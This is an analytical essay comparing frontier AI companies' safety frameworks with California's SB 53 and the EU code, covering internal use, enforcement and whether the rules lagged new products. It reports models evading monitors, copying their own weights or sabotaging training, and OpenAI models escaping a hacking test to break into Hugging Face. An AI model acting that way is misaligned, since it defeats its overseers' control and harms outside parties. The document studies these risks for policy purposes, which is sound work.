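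Developers that sign the code must assess risk throughout a model's life. Under Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that life begins at the start of the main training run. During development, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they might base on computing power, who has access to the model or what the model can reach. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

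Under the code, a company may proceed with the development, sale or "use" of a model only if the risk is acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own internal use. A company's report to the AI Office must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market. If the model stays inside the company, the AI Office may never get a report, whereas the company would still have to send California its summaries.

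The code is stronger on tools. Companies must test a model with tools and supporting software that match what they expect it to have in use. If new tools materially undermine a company's argument that an existing model is acceptably safe, the company must update its report, and it must complete a full assessment before selling the changed version. Anthropic's voluntary policy allowed the analysis of a new tool to come months after launch. However, the code has no separate standard for agents and mentions only a few possible safeguards for them, such as ways to identify an agent.

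For open weights, the code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, and it names fine-tuning as one kind of attack. A company's duty to protect a model against theft ends when it publishes the weights. The duty doesn't apply at all if someone else's open model is more capable, which makes sense because a thief would gain little. Recalling the model, one of the code's remedies for unacceptable risk, doesn't work once the weights are public.

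The code also treats AI models as possible insider threats. Companies must guard against models that copy out their own weights or sabotage training, for example by using sandboxes and checking training data for tampering. European Commission experts wrote this requirement a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would probably not have prevented that incident, because the models were already in an isolated environment.

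| Way of using a model | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | The framework must cover it; regular confidential summaries to the state | Allowed only if the risk is acceptable; the report is due at market launch |
| Old model with a new tool | New public report if the change is "substantial", which the developer defines | New assessment if the tool undermines the safety argument |
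| Open weights | Counts as deployment | Safeguards must suit the release; security duties end on publication |
| Loan to an outside tester | Not a deployment | Usually required as part of a full assessment |
| Training run | No separate testing duty | Lighter tests at trigger points; protection against self-copying and sabotage |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could have influenced the clauses in this history only if developers anticipated it.

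### Did the companies or the legislators come first?

Anthropic's rules on internal use date from October 2024 and OpenAI's from April 2025, before the final EU code and SB 53. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. California's legislators noted that the major developers already had frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it "would formalize practices" that many developers already followed. Anthropic had an interest in describing the bill this way, but the dates of the internal-use rules support its account.

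It is harder to tell what caused later clauses. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some internal deployments in September 2025, two months after the EU code came out. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, and Williams and Freund think the reports broadly match what companies must now tell California and the AI Office. A company that has to write such an analysis can publish a version of it with little extra work. But this is only a plausible motive, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its new policy.

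METR's sample framework, written for an imaginary developer, gives a cleaner comparison. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the EU code. In November, after California had passed SB 53, METR published a new version that added a section called "Internal use risk reports" and marked which passages came from the new law. In METR's reading, SB 53 mostly added reporting requirements. The EU code had already led METR to say that companies should assess internal use.

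### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI says the two overlap, but they differ in several ways on internal use.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use covered | Significant agents that advance the frontier; large-scale use of models with High cyber capability | "Some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
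| Main requirement | Safeguards against misalignment for those large-scale uses | Acceptable remaining risk before OpenAI approves internal use |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths, for example | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for example |
| Autonomy | Research category, with no threshold of its own | Part of three loss-of-control tiers |
| Penalty for a breach | None directly | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

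OpenAI's legal document applies to much smaller disasters, but it covers internally deployed models only "in some cases" and "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and mentions oversight, in nearly the same words, only as an example. The law therefore includes the risk that an employee uses an unreleased model to make a weapon, while OpenAI's scope sentence appears to exclude that risk. Other passages in OpenAI's document are broader, such as the definition of severe harm, which includes harm from the "use" of a model, so a court might interpret the document as covering more.

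Legislation brought autonomy back into OpenAI's formal risk categories after the company demoted it in 2025. The EU code lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI now has three tiers for that risk. A model reaches the second tier if it performs long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. It reaches the third tier if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

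These tiers may not change much in practice yet. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and the public document doesn't match each tier with specific safeguards. It does have a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high.

OpenAI's wording is also looser than the EU code's. The code commits signatories to running lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, whereas OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them. For EU purposes, the public document is only a summary, and the full framework, which the AI Office can access, may be firmer. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has an incentive to make them vague.

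### Anthropic's split

Anthropic separated its documents earlier, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first such plan from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary and reflect its own view of best practice.

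The compliance framework is stricter than the voluntary RSP in some respects. It covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has its own threshold in the current RSP. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas California's definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

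The split made a practical difference in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its legal framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, but removing whole categories of risk would presumably qualify. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new RSP of why Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company would probably have had to publish one.

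However, the law would not have stopped Anthropic from making the change or from dropping its commitment to pause, which it did in the same rewrite. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic did explain publicly why it dropped the pause commitment, but the law did not require it to, because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

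A company can reasonably keep a voluntary policy separate from its legally enforceable one, because it can then try an ambitious safeguard without risking a fine if the safeguard proves unworkable. If every sentence were enforceable, lawyers would probably remove the most useful ones. But readers need to know which document contains each promise, because the stronger promises may be in the voluntary policy, where the company can drop them at will.

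### What the state can enforce

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties when a company breaks SB 53's rules on frameworks and reports, although employees who work on safety risks can sue over violations of the law's whistleblower protections. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Because the state can hold a company only to the framework the company wrote, a vague framework is hard to violate.

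If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose again today, OpenAI could argue that the clause on safeguards for internal use is in its voluntary framework, which the law doesn't require it to follow. The state could reply that OpenAI itself says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule covers statements in voluntary documents too, so a company could break the law by publicly claiming to follow a voluntary framework that it ignores.

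California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing incidents, which IBTimes UK reported in November 2026, alleges a public nuisance. Such a claim generally doesn't depend on what a company promised in its framework.

SB 53's incident rules don't clearly cover the Hugging Face case. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is debatable whether models that escaped from a hacking test meet this description.

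The EU code is clearer here. It requires a company to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and names cyberattacks as an example. The code applies throughout a model's life, so a company can't exclude an incident merely because it happened during testing.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. Developers have to tell the office whether each incident involved internal use, so the reports could give the first official count of such cases. They will be anonymised and won't name the companies responsible.

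## Whether the frameworks lagged the products

One criticism of safety frameworks is that companies launch new kinds of products before writing rules for them. A product's lag is the number of days from its first release to customers until the first framework clause that governs it. The lag is negative if the clause came first.

The choice of what to count affects the length of the lag and can change whether the framework or the product appears to have come first. A company may release a product to a few customers months before releasing it to everyone else, and either date could count as the launch. A framework clause may only mention a kind of product, or it may require the company to do something about it. A product can also be new to one company when a competitor already has a rule for it.

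### The dates

Each interval in the table starts on the day a company announced a product to outside users, including limited previews. It ends with the first clause in the company's framework that names that way of using a model, even if the clause is conditional.

| Product | Launch | First matching clause | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, with browsing and code execution | 23 March 2023 | OpenAI's beta, 18 December 2023: the upper cyber grades assume a model with tools | 270 |
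| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 August 2023 | OpenAI's version 2, 15 April 2025: fine-tuning can reopen an assessment | 602 |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Anthropic's version 1.0, 19 September 2023: tests of autonomous models | −399 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | OpenAI's version 2: names agentic systems | 82 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Same | 72 |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's version 1.0 | −524 |
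| Codex, as a cloud agent | 16 May 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 | −31 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Same | −93 |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's version 2: names the release of weights | −112 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's version 2: names agentic systems | −296 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic's version 1.0, in a clause it has since replaced | −994 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's version 2: names agentic systems | −506 |

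Only the first product of each type is evidence of whether the frameworks lagged, and these products make up about half the table. Once a clause on agents exists, every later agent automatically gets a negative lag, so the majority of negative lags in the full table is weak evidence that the frameworks came first.

No developer had published a safety framework when the plugins came out. Anthropic published the first one 180 days later, so two-thirds of the plugins' 270-day lag reflects how new safety frameworks were.

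Anthropic's numbers also look better than they should. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its main rule on autonomous models by downgrading its 2023 autonomy threshold to a checkpoint. A week later, it launched computer use, its first Claude agent for customers. Anthropic did not connect the two events in its explanation.

### Operator and gpt-oss

Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, shows how much the result depends on the method of counting.

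| Count from | Count to | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's preview | Version 2 names agentic systems | 82 |
| ChatGPT plugins, as the first product that could act | Same | 754 |
| ChatGPT agent, as the wider release of Operator's abilities | Same | −93 |
| Operator's preview | OpenAI's beta grades autonomy | −402 |
| Operator's preview | Anthropic's first policy tests agents | −492 |
| Operator's preview | OpenAI's framework first requires safeguards for an agent (ChatGPT agent) | 175 |

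The fourth row is probably the fairest, because a high autonomy grade could block a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, lists Operator and deep research among the releases for which OpenAI had already published Preparedness findings. So OpenAI assessed both agents under the old rules.

The 82 days measure something narrower, the time from Operator's release until OpenAI's framework had a clause containing the word "agentic". That clause covers only systems that substantially advance the frontier, and Operator may not have met this condition. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped grading autonomy. A critic could say that OpenAI's rules for agents got weaker 82 days after Operator came out, which is a different complaint from saying that the rules came late.

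The result for gpt-oss is more robust. OpenAI required testing for the release of weights and did that testing before the launch, so the lag is still −112 days when measured to the first clause with a practical consequence.

The frameworks did lag the products if an earlier release counts as the first product. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, more than five years before version 2 of its safety framework, though nobody would now call that model dangerous. In a more serious case, Meta released Llama 2 for download in July 2023 and published its first safety framework about a year and a half later.

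A clause with a negative lag can still be a response to the product. Sam Altman announced on 31 March 2025, 15 days before Version 2, that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months, so the planned model may well have prompted the clause.

### How often the companies revise

Part of any lag is just the wait for the framework's next version. OpenAI's first two versions were 484 days apart, so the average wait for a product released on a random day between them would have been 242 days, even if each new version covered everything new. The wait for Operator was only 82 days, mainly because it came out near the end of that period.

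Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It has therefore had many more chances to add a clause, but it has used most of them to make other changes.

OpenAI promised in version 2 to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. A review that changed nothing would fulfill that promise, so the promise doesn't limit the lag. By early December 2026, version 2 was nearly 20 months old, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it. If version 2 failed to cover a kind of product that first appeared in May 2025, the lag for that product would already be longer than Operator's under almost any of the counts above.

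The clearest delay is in meeting a deadline that OpenAI set for itself. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but three months after Astra reached that level, OpenAI still had no published standard for safeguards there. Identifying this delay doesn't require deciding which product or which clause counts as the first, because OpenAI had said the update should come before the model.

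### What the lag argument needs

Dates alone don't show that a framework failed. The argument has three premises:

1. The product came first.
2. The framework's existing general wording did not cover it.
3. The gap mattered, meaning that an earlier clause would probably have changed what the company did or prevented some harm.

The third premise is the hardest to establish for the period before April 2025. That month, OpenAI said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a delay in adding a clause on plugins or fine-tuning could not have led to the kind of catastrophe the framework addresses.

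That was OpenAI's own judgment, and the margin was thin, since three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Someone could also object that the third premise is too demanding, because a safety rule should exist before anyone needs it. If a clause was late and nothing went wrong, the company may have been lucky that its models were still weak. But this objection shows only that the companies took a chance, not that the delay did any damage.

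| Way of using a model | Product first? | Missed by general wording? | Did the gap matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Yes | Mostly not | Little sign of it |
| Agents for customers | Depends on the count | Only partly | Possibly |
| Use inside the company | Almost certainly | Yes at OpenAI until 2025; partly at Anthropic | No known case before the clauses |
| Training and testing runs with tools | Yes | Largely | Yes |
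| Open weights | No for gpt-oss; yes at Meta | Meta had no framework at first | Unclear |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes at OpenAI; no at Anthropic | Unclear | Probably not at the time |
| Vetted and government customers | Mixed | Partly | Unclear |

**Tools** satisfy only the first premise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 frameworks both considered models with tools. OpenAI's beta framework was unclear about existing models that were given new tools, but that gap led to no known harm as severe as those the frameworks address.

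The frameworks' general wording covered agents fairly well. OpenAI tested Operator and deep research without a clause written for either. Prompt injection is the exception, since no framework gave it a category. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the relevant gap in Anthropic's rules was the lack of a threshold for cyberattacks, which version 3.4 still doesn't have. A clause on agents would have made little difference if hacking ability didn't trigger any safeguards.

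The beta version of OpenAI's framework left **internal use** out of its definition of deployment, although employees use a model before customers do. That lag is not the main explanation for the best-documented failure, the long-running model of 2026, which behaved in ways that OpenAI found only once staff were using it. By then, version 2 had included a clause on internal agents for more than a year, but OpenAI's tests still missed the problem. An earlier clause might have given the company more practice with such tests.

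OpenAI offered fine-tuning long before its framework mentioned the service, while Anthropic had a clause on filtering customers' training data before it let Bedrock customers fine-tune a model in 2024. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo stop refusing harmful requests. According to OpenAI, though, the models of that period could do little to help anyone cause a catastrophe.

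**Government use** lost coverage in Anthropic's framework even as it became more important. Anthropic put Claude on classified networks by June 2024 and added a clause on partners' environments to its framework that October, about four months later. Version 3.4 has no equivalent clause. Measuring lag doesn't capture this loss, because the lag ends when the first clause appears.

Only training and testing runs with tools clearly satisfy all three premises. The practice came before the rules, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run, and its models broke into another company. Anthropic's 2023 policy did require logs of training runs, but only for ASL-3 models. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with more general requirements, so the logging rule was probably gone before the first Claude model reached ASL-3 in May 2025.

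OpenAI says that raising security standards in its research environments "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A clause would have mattered because it would have forced the company to accept these drawbacks before an incident instead of after one.

### The reply from precaution

A defender of the frameworks can argue that a company that rates its models cautiously doesn't need a new clause for each product. If a model is treated as dangerous before the company is sure it is, the existing safeguards apply whether people use the model in a chat window or as an agent.

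OpenAI did this more than once. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) says the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw particular gains in how long models could work autonomously, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

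Less than two months after that statement, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It did not need to amend its framework to do so, and the rating took account of agents' ability to keep working, which made them dangerous.

Developers can also take precautions very quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from evaluations over the previous few days. It could hardly have revised its framework in that time.

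But a rating triggers only the duties that the framework already contains, and version 2 specified no safeguards for the Critical level. Even at the High level, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what GPT-5.3-Codex's rating required.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence against relying on precaution alone. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which was cautious enough, but its framework didn't connect that rating to monitoring during tests. Precautionary ratings work well when a familiar danger appears in a new product, but they don't help much when it appears at a stage for which the framework has no rules.

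### Did new products cause the amendments?

An amendment that follows a product may have another cause. A reasonable test is whether the company cites the new way of using models as a reason for the amendment, whether the text addresses that use, and whether the timing fits. If all three hold, the new use probably caused the amendment. If the text and timing fit but the stated reason is vague, the new use is only a possible cause.

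| Amendment | Main reason the company gave | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Experience with evaluations | Better explained otherwise |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Clarity about which capabilities need more than ASL-3 | Better explained otherwise |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Stronger and "increasingly agentic" systems, faster releases, experience | Consistent |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against certain insiders is unwarranted at ASL-3 | Better explained otherwise |
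| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, politics, the difficulty of acting alone | Better explained otherwise, except for its reports on internal models |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Clearer thresholds and better reporting | Better explained otherwise |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Legal requirements | Better explained otherwise |
| OpenAI's new safeguards, August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and Astra | Caused by runs with tools, through an incident |

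In its changelog, Anthropic never gives a product launch as a reason for a new version. Many of the reasons it gave in 2024 concern the practical work of testing. For example, it stopped using prespecified tests partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in neat levels.

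Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders in May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model, and the launch may have influenced the change. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to lead to mass misuse than theft was, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but the timing suggests that an upcoming product can also prompt a company to relax a rule. The change doesn't support the lag argument, however, because Opus 4 didn't introduce a new way of using models.

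Anthropic came closest to supporting the idea that new ways of deploying AI changed safety frameworks in a statement from February 2026. It said that large language models "were essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy, but that they could now browse the web, run code and take many steps by themselves. It added that new risks had emerged with each new capability.

Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting the policy. It said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that the political climate was anti-regulatory and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone, citing a RAND report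 that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Evidence about a model can also lag, arriving after the model's successor does. Adding a clause on agents or tools to the frameworks earlier wouldn't have helped, because the delay comes from the science.

OpenAI's version 2 is harder to judge. OpenAI said its systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", and the scope clause names several new ways of using models. But the clause isn't among the twelve key changes listed in the change log, and the announcement doesn't mention it either. If Operator or the plan for gpt-oss had been the main reason for the revision, OpenAI would probably have made the clause more prominent.

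Competitors' frameworks had some influence. OpenAI cites Anthropic's updated policy as a parallel for its own Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and says Meta's framework informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A company can therefore adopt a rule because a competitor has one, regardless of what it is about to launch. Similarly, Google DeepMind's 2025 clause on internal use could be a response to the EU's code as much as to the growing use of models for research.

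Anthropic names no products in its changelog, but this is only weak evidence that products had no influence, because a company would rather say that it has learned from experience than that it rewrote a rule to suit a product. The omission is better evidence of how Anthropic wants readers to understand its changes.

The August 2026 safeguards are the only clear case of causation. Twenty-eight days after disclosing the break-in, which happened during a test with tools, OpenAI cited it as a reason to require monitoring of such tests. But Astra was a second reason, and OpenAI's chief scientist also wanted to prepare for similar developments at other organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which relays Axios.

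OpenAI had been running models with tools for years by then, but it began requiring monitoring of every such run only after one had harmed an outsider. In response to the incident, OpenAI changed its practice much faster than its framework.

### What outside reviewers found

The independent reviews of 2025 and 2026 discussed in earlier sections examine the text of the frameworks and do not measure whether it lagged behind the products. Their most common criticism is that the text is too vague to constrain the company.

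The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is the most relevant, because it reviews version 2, the first to name several new ways of using models. It finds the structure more sensible than before. But version 2 generally doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the critic thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Under the table's method, the lag ends the day version 2 came out, because it has a clause on internal agents, though a lot was still missing by the critic's standard.

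METR found that three of the policies have no capability thresholds. The gap in these is more basic, because there is little in them that a new product could trigger, even if the company had mentioned the product early.

These reviewers worked mostly from published documents, and a published clause doesn't show whether the company followed it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about whether OpenAI had followed its clause on internal use. The clause was ten months old by then, and outsiders still couldn't establish whether the company had complied.
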